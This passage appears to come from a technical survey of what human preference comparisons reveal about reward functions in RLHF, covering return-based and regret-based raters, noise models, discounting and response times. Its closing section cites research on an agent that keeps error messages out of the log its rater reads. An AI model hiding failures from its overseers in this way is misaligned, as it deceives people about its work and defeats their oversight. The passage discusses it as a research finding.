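The choices show that the reward for walking on mud is exactly 1 lower than for walking on dry ground, but not whether the reward for dry ground is positive or negative. That sign determines whether the agent should finish the task.

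Learning algorithms have to set the reward at some level, and in practice they do so by convention. Knox and colleagues list several conventions and point out that the papers using them don't discuss the assumptions behind them. One convention sets the average reward to 0. If half the steps in the clips are muddy, a dry step then gets +0.5 and a muddy step −0.5, so the agent does best by staying on dry ground forever. Penalizing the squares of the rewards gives the same values here. Another convention restricts each reward to between −1 and 1. Since the rewards for the two kinds of step must differ by 1, a dry step gets a value between 0 and 1 and can't get its true value of −1.

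Many researchers also make every episode last the same number of steps, which makes the shift harmless. Knox and colleagues suspect that they do this partly because return-based learning fails in other tasks. But a fixed length changes the task, because when an agent reaches the goal early, the designer has to decide what happens in the remaining steps and what reward to give for them.

When all clips have the same length, comparisons can leave more than a constant shift in the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues left the effect of limits on length to future work, but the corridor gives one example. Suppose its cells are numbered in order and every step moves the agent by exactly one cell. Adding 1 to the reward for each step that leaves an even cell and subtracting 1 for each step that leaves an odd cell doesn't change the return of any two-step clip, because every such clip contains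 one step of each kind. In this case the change is potential shaping and does no damage. Comparing one-step clips would reveal it, since those comparisons leave only the constant shift and the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined.

### Single steps and the discount factor

Another drawback of one-step clips is that the choice probabilities don't depend on the discount factor γ. Discounting begins with the second step, so the return of a single transition is just its reward.

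One of the two routes in the previous section has a single reward of 3, and the other has a reward of 2 twice. The longer route is better if 2 + 2γ is greater than 3, that is, if γ is above 0.5. A learner who knows all three rewards exactly but not γ can't tell which route to take. If the rater instead compares whole routes, with β = 1, the rater prefers the longer route 69% of the time when γ is 0.9 and 45% of the time when γ is 0.4.

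Longer clips help identify the discount factor γ only if the rater discounts within them. If the rater adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, as is commonly assumed, γ doesn't affect the choices at any clip length. Knox and colleagues conclude that with one-step clips, the learner needs to be given γ along with the comparisons, and the same is true of longer clips when the rater doesn't discount.

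### A known reward after the end

Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the level of the reward by giving the learner one reward in advance. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, in which every action leads back to the same state. They set the reward for each step in this state to 0 and include some clips that contain such steps. All clips still have the same length, but they now differ in how many steps the agent takes before the episode ends.

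In the corridor, one clip might show a dry step into the goal followed by a waiting step, for a return of −1, and another might show two dry steps elsewhere, for a return of −2. With β = 1, the rater prefers the clip that reaches the goal 73% of the time. If each dry step gave +1 instead, the returns would be 1 and 2, and the rater would prefer that clip 27% of the time. A clip of only waiting steps would return 0 under every reward function the learner considers, so it can replace the empty segment.

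For their dataset of human choices, Knox and colleagues took three-step clips that ended an episode, removed the first one or two steps, and added the same number of waiting steps at the end. They then paired each altered clip with its original. Without such pairs, return-based learning failed badly in their experiments. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 pairs with computer-generated choices to compensate for the same weakness.

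The repair assumes that raters also value the time after an episode at 0, which can't be checked from the comparisons. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since finishing may free the agent for other useful work. If a rater values each waiting step at +1 for this reason, the clip that reaches the goal is worth 0 to the rater and the other clip is still worth −2, so the lead is 2 instead of 1. A learner that fixes the value of waiting at 0 can fit this lead only by setting the value of a dry step to −2. The resulting agent will put too much weight on finishing quickly, unless the time it frees up really is worth that much.

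Knox and colleagues observe that Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorems by defining the reward in terminal states as 0. So identifying the level of the reward from clips that run past the end depends on this definition as well as on the rater's choices.

### The gamble

None of these problems affects the choice of action in the gamble. Every episode lasts one step, so a constant shift is harmless and discounting plays no role. Suppose that the rater judges by return with β = 1 and compares the three possible outcomes:

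| Reward function | Probability of preferring winning to safe | Probability of preferring safe to losing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.769 | 0.731 | risky |
| B | 0.690 | 0.731 | safe |
| C | 0.574 | 0.525 | risky |

Each row has different probabilities, so this rater separates all three reward functions.

The table also shows which action is best. Risky is best when winning is further above safe in reward than losing is below it, which means that the rater prefers winning to safe more often than they prefer safe to losing. This holds for A and C but not for B. We can check this without knowing β or the level of the reward. Doubling β would change all six probabilities but not which of the two in each row is larger.

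Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, whereas a decision between a risky and a safe action also depends on its strength. In the gamble, the learner has to infer the strength from how often the rater errs. Under A, the frequencies for the two pairs differ by less than 0.04, so the learner needs about 1,070 choices per pair before the difference reaches two standard errors.

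Higher stakes can make the problem worse. In the original version of the gamble, where the loss is 10, a rater with β = 1 would choose safe over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 choices, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. Identifying the best action requires telling these two rates apart, and a rater who never erred would make the same choices whether the prize was 9 or 11.

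## What is lost if the rater never errs, or errs in an unknown way?

A rater who never errs shows which of two returns is higher, but not by how much. In the gamble, such a rater always picks winning over safe and safe over losing, whether the reward function is A, B or C. The choices therefore can't show whether risky is the best action, which it is under A and C but not under B. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy choices leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, but add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

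### Segments of every length

Suppose again that the rater compares all possible segments, of any length. Error-free choices between single transitions reveal the order of their rewards, and choices between a transition and an empty segment reveal whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Any two reward functions that fit the choices must therefore agree on both, except on impossible transitions, so a zero-preserving monotonic transformation links them. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes a choice, because it multiplies every return by the same number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity always lies between positive scaling and zero-preserving monotonic transformations, and that exactly where depends on the environment.

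The gamble is a case where the rater's choices constrain the reward function least. Each episode has one step, so no segment adds two rewards together, and every positive w and negative l produce the same choices. For the case where choices constrain it most, Skalse and colleagues use a process with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once gives the same return as taking the first one twice, so the rater is indifferent. Any reward function that reproduces this tie must make the second reward 1 + γ times the first, which leaves only the scale undetermined.

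In the gamble too, comparing longer segments can reveal the sizes of rewards as well as their order. Suppose the gamble restarts after each round, without discounting, and the rater compares a win and a loss with two safe rounds. The win and the loss together return 0.2 under A and −0.2 under B, so this single comparison shows which action is best. Five wins and six losses return exactly 0 under A, so the rater is indifferent between them and eleven safe rounds, which fixes the ratio of w to −l at 6 to 5.

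Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove a general version. Their rater compares undiscounted segments built from any sequence of states and actions, even sequences that the environment could not produce. Error-free choices then determine the reward function up to a positive scale and a constant. If two candidate reward functions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, disagree about some transition, a long enough mixture of the best and worst transitions can have an average reward between the two disputed values. The rater's choice between this mixture and equally many repetitions of the disputed transition rules out one of the candidates. The proof does not determine the constant because it compares only segments of equal length.

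Heavy discounting can undo this. If γ is 0.1 in the repeated gamble, the first round in which two segments differ outweighs all later rounds together, under both A and B. That round alone then determines which segment the rater prefers, and A and B again produce the same choices.

### Complete trajectories

In a deterministic environment, a learner needs only the order of complete trajectories to find an optimal policy. The best policy from an initial state produces the trajectory that the rater ranks highest among those starting there. For any other reachable state, the learner can compare trajectories that follow the same path to that state and differ only afterwards. When chance affects the outcome, the order is not enough, as the gamble shows.

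Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize how much of the reward function this order leaves undetermined. They show that k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and masks of unreachable transitions never change the order, but other changes may preserve it too. For example, going from A to B is not a combination of these three, yet it preserves the order of the gamble's trajectories.

No later paper seems to have worked out the full set of changes. Skalse and colleagues also left open whether there is any environment where positive scaling is the only zero-preserving monotonic transformation that keeps the order. One such environment has a single state and three actions with rewards 0, 0.3 and 1, where the process runs forever and γ is 0.9. Repeating the middle action returns 3. Sequences of the best and worst actions can return anything from 0 to 10 (there are no gaps as long as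 γ is at least 1/2), so one of them also returns exactly 3. Any reward function with the same order must reproduce that tie, so its middle reward must be 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Only the scale and a constant shift can still vary, and a transformation that keeps 0 at 0 can't include a shift. The shift is potential shaping here because the process never ends, so the three changes that Skalse and colleagues list are the only ones in this environment.

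### Clips that are too short

Knox and colleagues prove that a rater who compares clips by return and never errs does not always make choices that identify the optimal policies, and give two counterexamples. One is the original version of the gamble. The other involves no chance and depends on the length of the clips.

For example, an agent on a ledge can jump to the ground for a reward of −4 or walk down two stairs for −1 each. Reaching the ground ends the episode. The stairs return −2 in total, so walking is best. A rater who sees one-step clips prefers either stair to the jump. If each stair gave −3 instead, the rater would have the same preference, but the stairs would return −6 in total, so jumping would be best. Adding clips of waiting on the ground, worth 0, doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the rater prefers waiting to a stair and a stair to the jump in both.

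Two-step clips would resolve this example, since the rater could compare both stairs with a jump followed by a waiting step. But the same construction works for any fixed clip length if the staircase has one more step than the clips. For two-step clips, take three stairs that each give either −1 or −1.5. Two stairs return −2 or −3, both better than the jump. All three return −3, which is better than the jump, or −4.5, which is worse, so the best action depends on which stair reward is correct.

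With a Boltzmann rater, the error rates would distinguish a stair reward of −1 from one of −3 even in one-step clips. If β = 1, the rater prefers a stair to the jump 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A rater who chose by regret without error would also reveal the best action in both of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples.

### Choices between lotteries

Sizes can also come from an error-free rater who compares gambles instead of outcomes. A lottery over trajectories assigns a probability to each trajectory, and this rater picks the lottery with the higher expected return. In the running example, the learner can offer a choice between safe and a lottery that wins with probability q and loses otherwise. The rater is indifferent when qw + (1 − q)l = 0, so the break-even probability is

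q = −l/(w − l)

| Reward function | Break-even probability of winning | Ratio of w to −l |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45.5% | 1.2 |
| B | 55.6% | 0.8 |
| C | 25% | 3 |

Each answer shows only whether the break-even point is above or below the probability on offer. The learner can locate that point to within 0.1 percentage points in ten questions by halving the remaining range each time. With a fair coin, the risky option is best if the break-even probability is below 50%. The scale remains unknown, because doubling both w and l does not change q.

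John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices of this kind determine a person's utilities up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. Skalse and colleagues apply this theorem by treating a trajectory's return as its utility. The scale factor corresponds to positive scaling of the reward and the constant to k-initial potential shaping, so lottery choices determine the reward function up to these two transformations and a mask of unreachable transitions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) includes a proof that shaping preserves the order of such lotteries. If two lotteries have the same distribution of starting states, the potential can differ between initial states, because its average contribution is the same for both lotteries and cancels.

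This is enough information to rank all policies, because following a policy is a lottery over trajectories. But Marklund and Van Roy point out that infinite trajectories, let alone distributions over them, contain too much data for a person to process. The method also assumes that raters combine probabilities and returns exactly as in the formula for expected return.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), discussing the work of Patrick Suppes, distinguish three ways to infer the sizes of utilities from choices: choice under uncertainty, stochastic choice and choice under certainty. Lotteries are an example of the first, and the long segments of the repeated gamble are an example of the third. Stochastic choice treats the rater's errors as data and does not require the Boltzmann formula.

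### An unknown error curve

Suppose the rater picks the first option with probability F(d), where d is its lead and F is an increasing function that the learner doesn't know but that is the same for every pair. The probability of preferring winning to safe is then F(w), and that of preferring safe to losing is F(−l). Since F is increasing, the larger probability corresponds to the larger gap. Under A the probabilities are 0.769 and 0.731, so w exceeds −l and risky is best. Under B they are 0.690 and 0.731, so safe is best. Neither conclusion depends on the logistic formula, and both would hold with Thurstone's normal curve or the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues added, since F would still increase with the lead.

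Gérard Debreu gave the classical result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He assumed that if a rater prefers a to b at least as often as c to d, then the rater also prefers a to c at least as often as b to d. He also assumed that the options are varied enough to leave no gaps in the choice probabilities. Then one can assign scores to the options so that larger differences in score always go with higher choice probabilities, and these scores are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. A learner with enough options can therefore recover the relative sizes of differences in reward without knowing the curve that relates them to choice probabilities.

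Comparisons among the gamble's three outcomes are enough to identify the best action if the coin is fair, but not for every coin. If the chance of winning were 0.4, risky would be best only if w exceeded 1.5 times −l. It would not be best under A, but it would be under a second reward function with w = 1.6 and l = −1. With some increasing curve, this second function produces exactly the same probabilities as A does with the logistic curve, so the learner could not tell which action to take.

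More outcomes would resolve this. Suppose the learner finds an outcome m such that the rater prefers safe to m exactly as often as m to losing. Then m is halfway between safe and losing, at −0.5 if safe is 0 and losing is −1. Suppose the learner also finds an outcome h that the rater prefers to safe as often as safe to m, which puts h at +0.5. If the rater prefers winning to h more often than safe to losing, then w exceeds 1.5.

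### Errors that differ between pairs

All of this fails if the error curve can differ from pair to pair. Suppose the rater is Boltzmann on every pair but judges some pairs more carefully than others, perhaps because one clip is easier to see. The table compares a rater who has reward A and is equally careful on every pair with a rater who has reward B and whose β varies between pairs.

| Comparison | Lead under A | β with A | Lead under B | β with B | Choice probability in both cases |
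|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning over safe | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.769 |
| Safe over losing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Winning over losing | 2.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.22 | 0.900 |

The choices are identical under A and B, but risky is best under A and safe is best under B. A moderate difference in care, a factor of 1.5, is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the learner can't limit how β varies, it can learn only which option the rater favours in each pair, and nothing from the size of each probability, just as with a rater who never errs.

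If errors are lopsided, the option a person chooses more often can be the one they value less on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, give an example in which a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the lottery's utility is higher on average, by about 0.05, because it sometimes leads by as much as 2.31, while the sure payment never leads by more than 0.83. If the noise can have any shape, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this as well known to specialists but rarely stated.

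The conclusion depends on treating the average of the fluctuating utilities as the person's true preference. If the median were the right summary, the 60% majority would mean that the person prefers the sure payment. But the average is the natural target for an agent that maximises expected return.

The problem also arises with real data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which David Buschena and David Zilberman analysed one set of risky choices. Alternatives to expected utility theory did better than the theory itself when the analysis assumed equal noise in all choices, but no better when it allowed the noise to vary.

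### Response times

People usually take longer over close calls, so the time a choice takes helps show how much the two options differ in reward. This could help even with a rater who never errs. If that rater picks winning over safe more quickly than safe over losing, then w is larger than −l.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues extend the idea to noisy choices. They assume that the rater acts on a momentary lead, which fluctuates around the true one, and that larger momentary leads produce faster choices. Their first test counts the choices made within one second, within two seconds and so on. If x has been chosen at least as often as y by every deadline, then the average utility of x is at least as high as that of y, whatever the shape of the noise. Response times would reveal a lopsided distribution like the one in the lottery example, because large leads for the less popular option would produce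 quick choices of it. The fastest choices in that example all favour the lottery, but the sure payment is chosen more often overall, so the test is inconclusive, whereas relying on the overall majority would have given the wrong answer.

To find the best action in the gamble, the learner also needs to compare the sizes of two gaps. Another proof by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues shows how to do this if the noise is symmetric, even when its amount differs between pairs. Symmetry around a true lead of d means that a momentary lead below 0, which causes an error, is as likely as one above 2d. In the table above, the rater errs on 23.1% of the comparisons between winning and safe, so the momentary lead is above 2w in another 23.1% of them. These are the fastest choices of winning, and the slowest of them shows how long the rater takes when the lead is exactly 2w.

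Suppose the rater takes 6/x seconds to choose an option with a momentary lead of x. Choosing winning over safe then takes 6/2.4 = 2.5 seconds under A and 6/1.6 = 3.75 seconds under B, while choosing safe over losing takes 3 seconds under both. The rater chooses faster when the lead is larger, so the learner can now tell A from B by comparing the two times. It doesn't have to know the formula 6/x, but the relation between lead and time must be the same for both pairs.

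A more specific model yields the size of each gap directly. In the drift-diffusion model, the rater accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to its lead d. The rater chooses when the total reaches b in favour of either option. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that this gives the Boltzmann formula with β = 2b. A rater with a higher b makes fewer errors but takes longer, with an average time of

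(b/d) × tanh(bd)

The choice probability gives the product bd, and the average time then separates d from b. For winning over safe, bd is 0.6 in both cases in the table, but the average time is 0.22 under A and 0.50 under B, in the model's units. This works even if b differs between pairs, as long as the evidence is equally noisy for all pairs. If the noise also varied, many different leads would again fit the same probability and average time. Echenique and colleagues study pools of raters with different preferences, and they assume a single unknown b, which they estimate from the response times.

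Actual response times also include the time it takes to read or watch the options, so a long answer may make a comparison look close, and a slow reader may seem to have weak preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, and fit rewards so that faster choices in a group tend to have larger reward gaps. In simulations with artificial response times, their method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of a model trained on choices alone. Their experiments with language models used agreement between raters, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference. According to Echenique and colleagues, the standard datasets of preferences for language models don't yet record response times, although collecting them would take little effort.

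## What does a rater who judges by regret reveal?

A rater who judges by regret looks at how good the decisions in a clip were, and so prefers the corridor clip that heads for the goal, although both clips have the same return. Knox and colleagues introduced the regret model with a similar pair of clips and expect most readers to share that preference. Clips of good and bad play also have the same return in chess, football and any other task where the reward stays constant until the end. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so all clips that stop short of the goal have the same return.

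The worse clip can also have the higher return. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −5 and everything else 0, the speeding car has the higher return, 0 against −5. But it starts in a position worth 0 and ends in one worth −100, so its regret is 100. The other car starts in a position worth −5, since a scrape is the best it can still achieve. It receives that −5 and ends in a position worth 0, so its regret is 0.

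### Two formulas for regret

If chance plays no role, the regret of an n-step segment with return G is

V*(s₀) − (G + γⁿV*(sₙ))

The regret of a trajectory segment is the value available at its start, V*(s₀), minus the reward the agent collected and the value it can still collect from the segment's end. Two complete trajectories from the same state have the same V*(s₀), and V* at the end of each is 0. They therefore differ in regret only by their difference in return, so a rater who judges by regret makes the same choices as one who judges by return.

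With chance, this formula blames the agent for bad luck. In the gamble under reward A, V*(start) is 0.1. An agent that plays risky and loses would have a regret of 0.1 − (−1) = 1.1, and one that plays safe would have a regret of only 0.1, although risky is the better decision. Knox and colleagues therefore correct for luck, which they measure by how far the outcome of a transition exceeds the average for that action:

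luck = R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − Q*(s, a)

Adding this to the transition's regret, V*(s) − (R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')), leaves V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is −A*(s, a). The regret of a whole segment is then

−(A*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(s₁, a₁) + γ²A*(s₂, a₂) + …)

Without discounting, this regret is the negative of the sum of optimal advantages, as before. Losing the gamble now has a regret of 0 under A. With γ above 0, a segment's regret is 0 if every action in it was optimal and positive otherwise, regardless of the random outcomes.

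### Why the best policies can always be found

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret identify the set of optimal policies in every environment. The rater compares all pairs of segments of one fixed length, possibly a single step. The learner knows neither the reward function nor the discount factor, and picks any pair of them that reproduces the rater's choice probabilities.

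The proof first uses the choices to rank the segments, which is possible because the rater picks the one with the lower regret more than half the time. No regret is below 0, and some segments reach 0, since an agent can start anywhere and act optimally. The top-ranked segments are therefore exactly those with a regret of 0. An action a is optimal in state s if and only if some top-ranked segment begins with a in s. The ranking thus gives the optimal actions in every state, which determine the set of optimal policies. The learned reward function and discount factor produce the same ranking as the true ones, so they have the same optimal policies.

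The argument uses only the direction of each preference, so it works for a rater who never errs, for a Boltzmann rater and for one whose errors follow Thurstone's curve. It also works if the rater is more careful on some pairs than on others. In the gamble, such uneven care prevented a learner from finding the best action when the rater judged by return. The argument can still fail if the errors are lopsided, because most choices may then favour the segment with the higher regret.

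The table applies this to four earlier examples, using one-step clips. In each row, the learner has to tell two cases apart.

| Example | Clips compared | Regrets in one case | Regrets in the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble: prize of 1.2 or 0.8 | Risky, safe | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Ledge: −1 or −3 per stair | First stair, jump | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Corridor, one step from the goal, γ = 0.9: −1 or +1 per step | Into the goal, away from it | 0 and 1.71 | 9 and 0 |
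| Two routes: γ of 0.9 or 0.4 | First step of the long route, the short route | 0 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0 |

In every row, a rater who judges by regret prefers a different clip in each case. An error-free rater who judged these clips by return would make the same choices in both cases. In the corridor and the two routes, adding Boltzmann errors wouldn't make that rater's choices distinguish the cases either.

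The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true discount factor, but the learner can find the right optimal policies without it. One reward function with those optimal policies is A* itself, treated as a reward. An agent using this reward has to look only one step ahead, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the discount factor makes no difference to the best policy. The discount factor does make a difference for other reward functions, so the learner has to keep each one together with the discount factor it was fitted with.

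### What the sizes of the errors add

A Boltzmann regret rater with a known β also reveals how bad each mistake is. Take a segment that begins with action a in state s and then continues optimally, and compare it with a segment in which every action is optimal. The first has a regret of −A*(s, a) and the second has a regret of 0. If the rater picks the flawless segment with probability p, then

A*(s, a) = −(1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

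Suppose that each step in the corridor gives −1, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. If the rater prefers stepping into the goal to stepping away from it 84.7% of the time, stepping away has an optimal advantage of −1.71. The step into the goal could be replaced by an optimal segment starting in any state, because all optimal segments have a regret of 0. This gives the learner a fixed zero point, which a rater who judges by return provides only if the segments differ in length or run past the end of an episode.

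With longer segments, the learner can find γ too, because the same mistake one step later adds only γ times as much regret (here, 1.54 instead of 1.71). A* and γ determine the regret of every segment and therefore every choice probability, so once the learner has found them, further comparisons reveal nothing more about the reward function.

Skalse and colleagues prove in an appendix that A* determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Two reward functions with the same A* can differ in their optimal values, which potential shaping can make equal, and in how they distribute the average rewards across the possible next states. There are no other differences because the optimal values and advantages together determine those averages.

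Together, the two papers imply that if β and γ are known, the choices of a Boltzmann regret rater determine the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. If the rater sees only segments from reachable states, the rewards of unreachable transitions are also undetermined. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions per state, the rater's choices leave 10 of the 40 average rewards undetermined, one for each state's potential.

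This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy in the same environment. If β is unknown, the reward is also ambiguous up to positive scaling, and the three transformations together are exactly those that preserve the ranking of all policies. A Boltzmann regret rater therefore reveals just enough to rank every policy. If β is known, the rater also reveals the exact gaps that entropy-regularised policies depend on.

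An error-free regret rater may reveal less. With the "forfeit" action added to the gamble under A, the regrets are 0 for risky, 0.1 for safe and 0.6 for forfeit. If the reward for forfeiting were −5 instead of −0.5, its regret would be 5.1, but the rater would make the same choices between one-step clips. The learner would still know that risky is best, but not whether a policy that forfeits 5% of the time and otherwise plays risky is better than always playing safe.

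Demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity as regret comparisons. Skalse and colleagues consider a demonstrator who takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), and show that this policy also determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. In the gamble under A with β = 1, such a demonstrator plays risky 52.5% of the time, the same rate at which a regret rater with the same β prefers risky to safe.

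### The gamble, and learning from limited data

A regret rater treats winning and losing as the same decision, so there is only one informative comparison in the gamble. With β = 1, the choice probabilities are:

| Reward function | Probability of preferring risky to safe | Probability of preferring winning to losing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.525 | 0.5 |

The rater's comparisons distinguish B from A and C, but not A from C, because A and C differ by successor redistribution. That difference doesn't affect the best action while the coin stays fair, but it can if the odds change.

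With stakes this small, the learner needs about 1,600 choices before the preference for risky under A is two standard errors from 50%. In the original gamble, with a loss of 10 and a prize of 11, the gap between the two actions is 0.5, so the rater prefers risky 62% of the time and about 63 choices are enough. With a return rater, these larger stakes made the task much harder.

Knox and colleagues compared the two models with limited data in 100 randomly generated, deterministic grid worlds. Simulated raters judged pairs of three-step clips by return or by regret, and the learner always assumed the model the raters used. At every dataset size, learning from regret produced near-optimal policies in more of these worlds than learning from return did, whether or not the raters made errors. The simulated raters knew the optimal values exactly, so these results show how useful regret judgements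 would be if people could supply them.

Learning from regret takes more computation, however. To test how well a candidate reward function fits the choices, the learner has to find the best policy for that candidate, and the best policy changes with the candidate. To avoid solving the whole planning problem each time, Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies and record the expected total of each reward feature (collisions with roadblocks, for example) under each policy. The learner can then quickly calculate the value of every policy in the set under a new candidate, and it uses the highest value as an estimate of V*. The estimate is poor if the set contains no good policy for that candidate.

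Hejna and colleagues avoid the planning problem by learning a policy directly. They use the entropy-regularised setting, where the best policy π* satisfies

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

Here A* includes the value of entropy, weighted by α. A segment's score is therefore α times the discounted sum of the log probabilities of its actions under the policy. The learner adjusts the policy until these scores explain the rater's choices. In the gamble under A with α = 0.1, the best policy plays risky 73.1% of the time and safe 26.9%. Risky therefore scores higher than safe by 0.1 × (ln 0.731 − ln 0.269) = 0.1, the same difference as before.

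This method rules out a constant shift, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons recover the optimal policy in this setting. With a limited dataset, many policies may fit equally well, including some that mostly take actions the rater never saw.

### Why two papers disagree about return

Knox and colleagues conclude that return comparisons don't generally identify a suitable reward function, whereas Skalse and colleagues show that they can determine the reward function completely, except on impossible transitions. Both conclusions are correct because they rest on different assumptions.

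| | Knox and colleagues | Skalse and colleagues | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment lengths | One fixed length | Every length, including empty segments | Segments of different lengths reveal a constant shift |
| Errors | None in one of their three negative results; the other two also hold with Boltzmann errors | Boltzmann errors with a known β for the complete result | Error rates reveal the sizes of rewards |
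| Discount factor | Unknown | Known | One-step returns don't depend on it |
| Standard of success | The right optimal policies in every environment and for every fixed length | A description of all the reward functions that fit, in a given environment | A single counterexample settles the question under the standard in the left column |

Under the assumptions they share, both papers find that error-free return comparisons can fail to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

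The papers also agree that relying on the exact form of the errors is risky. Knox and colleagues call it "an undesirable crutch", because the errors are supposed to represent human mistakes, which few people would expect to follow a precise formula. This is a good reason to value a model that identifies the best policies without using the sizes of the errors, but the advantage applies only if people actually judge by regret.

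A rater who judges by regret is better by the standard of Knox and colleagues. But Boltzmann return comparisons of every length are better for learning as much as possible about the reward function, because they reveal shaping and redistribution.

With one-step clips, return comparisons separate A from C but can't detect a constant shift in the corridor, while regret comparisons detect the shift but can't separate A from C. A learner could use both if it were told which judgement the rater was making each time. Return comparisons would determine the rewards up to a constant, and regret comparisons would then fix the constant in any task where the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting both kinds of data for this reason.

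### Change in expected return

A rater might also consider where a clip leaves the agent but still give credit for luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats this as a separate model, in which the rater judges the change in expected return. With discounting, this is

G + γⁿV*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

This formula equals regret with the sign reversed only when outcomes don't depend on chance. The researchers used it to teach people to judge by regret because it is easier to understand. The table shows the gamble under A.

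| Outcome | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Losing | −1 | −1.1 | 0 |

The paper's example is a delivery game in which tunnels send a van to a random location. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from the goal and a bad one when it is close. If a van near the goal enters a tunnel and happens to come out right beside the goal, the expected return may increase, but the decision still has positive regret.

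In the gamble, all three outcomes start in the same state and end the episode, so this rater chooses exactly as a return rater would. If the rater makes no errors, the choices therefore can't reveal the best action. Knox and colleagues note this weakness in the version of regret that doesn't correct for luck, which amounts to the same model.

A Boltzmann rater who judges by change in expected return reveals more about the reward function than one who judges by regret. For a single transition, the quantity judged is

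R(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s)

which is the original reward shaped with the potential V*. Comparisons between single transitions determine these shaped rewards up to a common constant. Averaged over the next states, a shaped reward equals A*(s, a), and in every state the largest of these averages must be 0. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, this fixes the constant. Shaping the original reward doesn't change these values, because V* changes by the opposite amount. With β and γ known, the choices therefore determine the reward function up to potential shaping and the rewards of impossible transitions. Unlike the regret rater, this one separates A from C.

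### Does the rater have to know the best way to act?

Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model assumes raters know the best way to act, though people often want help from AI systems because they can't make good decisions themselves. *SP3O* raises the same objection.

To identify the optimal policies, the theorem requires only that the rater favour the segment with the lower regret more often than not. The rater doesn't have to know how large each mistake is. Longer segments can also make the task easier. If the environment has no randomness, two segments that start in the same state differ in regret only through their returns and the values of their final states. If both run to the end of the episode, the final values are 0, so the rater can compare the returns without knowing the best way to act. A person who can't play chess well can still compare two finished games by their results,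 but comparing two openings requires judging the resulting positions.

More comparisons average out occasional slips, but they don't correct a mistaken idea of good play. A beginner who thinks that every queen sacrifice is a blunder will prefer the wrong clip each time a sacrifice would have won. The learner would then find a reward function that explains the beginner's choices, and could learn a policy that never sacrifices the queen. The objection is sound in this sense, and it also qualifies the comparison between the two models. A return rater only has to know how much reward each clip contains, and the learner works out how to act. A regret rater has to work out much of that before comparing the clips, which is partly why their choices reveal so much.

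*SP3O* proposes a less demanding judgement. The rater adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how well the policy being watched, rather than an optimal agent, would do from where the clip ends. This rater still prefers a clip that approaches the goal if the policy is likely to continue towards it. For a clip of a single state and action, the score is Q^π(s, a), the expected return of taking a in s and then following the current policy π.

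If a rater of this kind never errs, their comparisons of actions in the same state reveal which action would do best if the agent followed π afterwards. Switching to the best action in every state gives a better policy, unless π is already optimal. With finitely many states and actions, repeating this step eventually produces an optimal policy. This is a standard procedure called policy iteration. The rater never has to know the best way to act, but does have to predict how each new policy will behave and compare clips again whenever the policy changes.

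## What if the rater sees only part of the behaviour, holds false beliefs, or is several people?

The results so far assume one rater who sees everything in a clip. Real raters often miss part of what an agent does, misjudge what will happen next or disagree with each other, and their choices then determine less of the reward function.

### What the rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use the example of an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The rater reads only the log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. In their model, the rater assigns a probability to every trajectory that could have produced the log and judges the log by the expected return over those trajectories. The rater's errors follow the Boltzmann rule.

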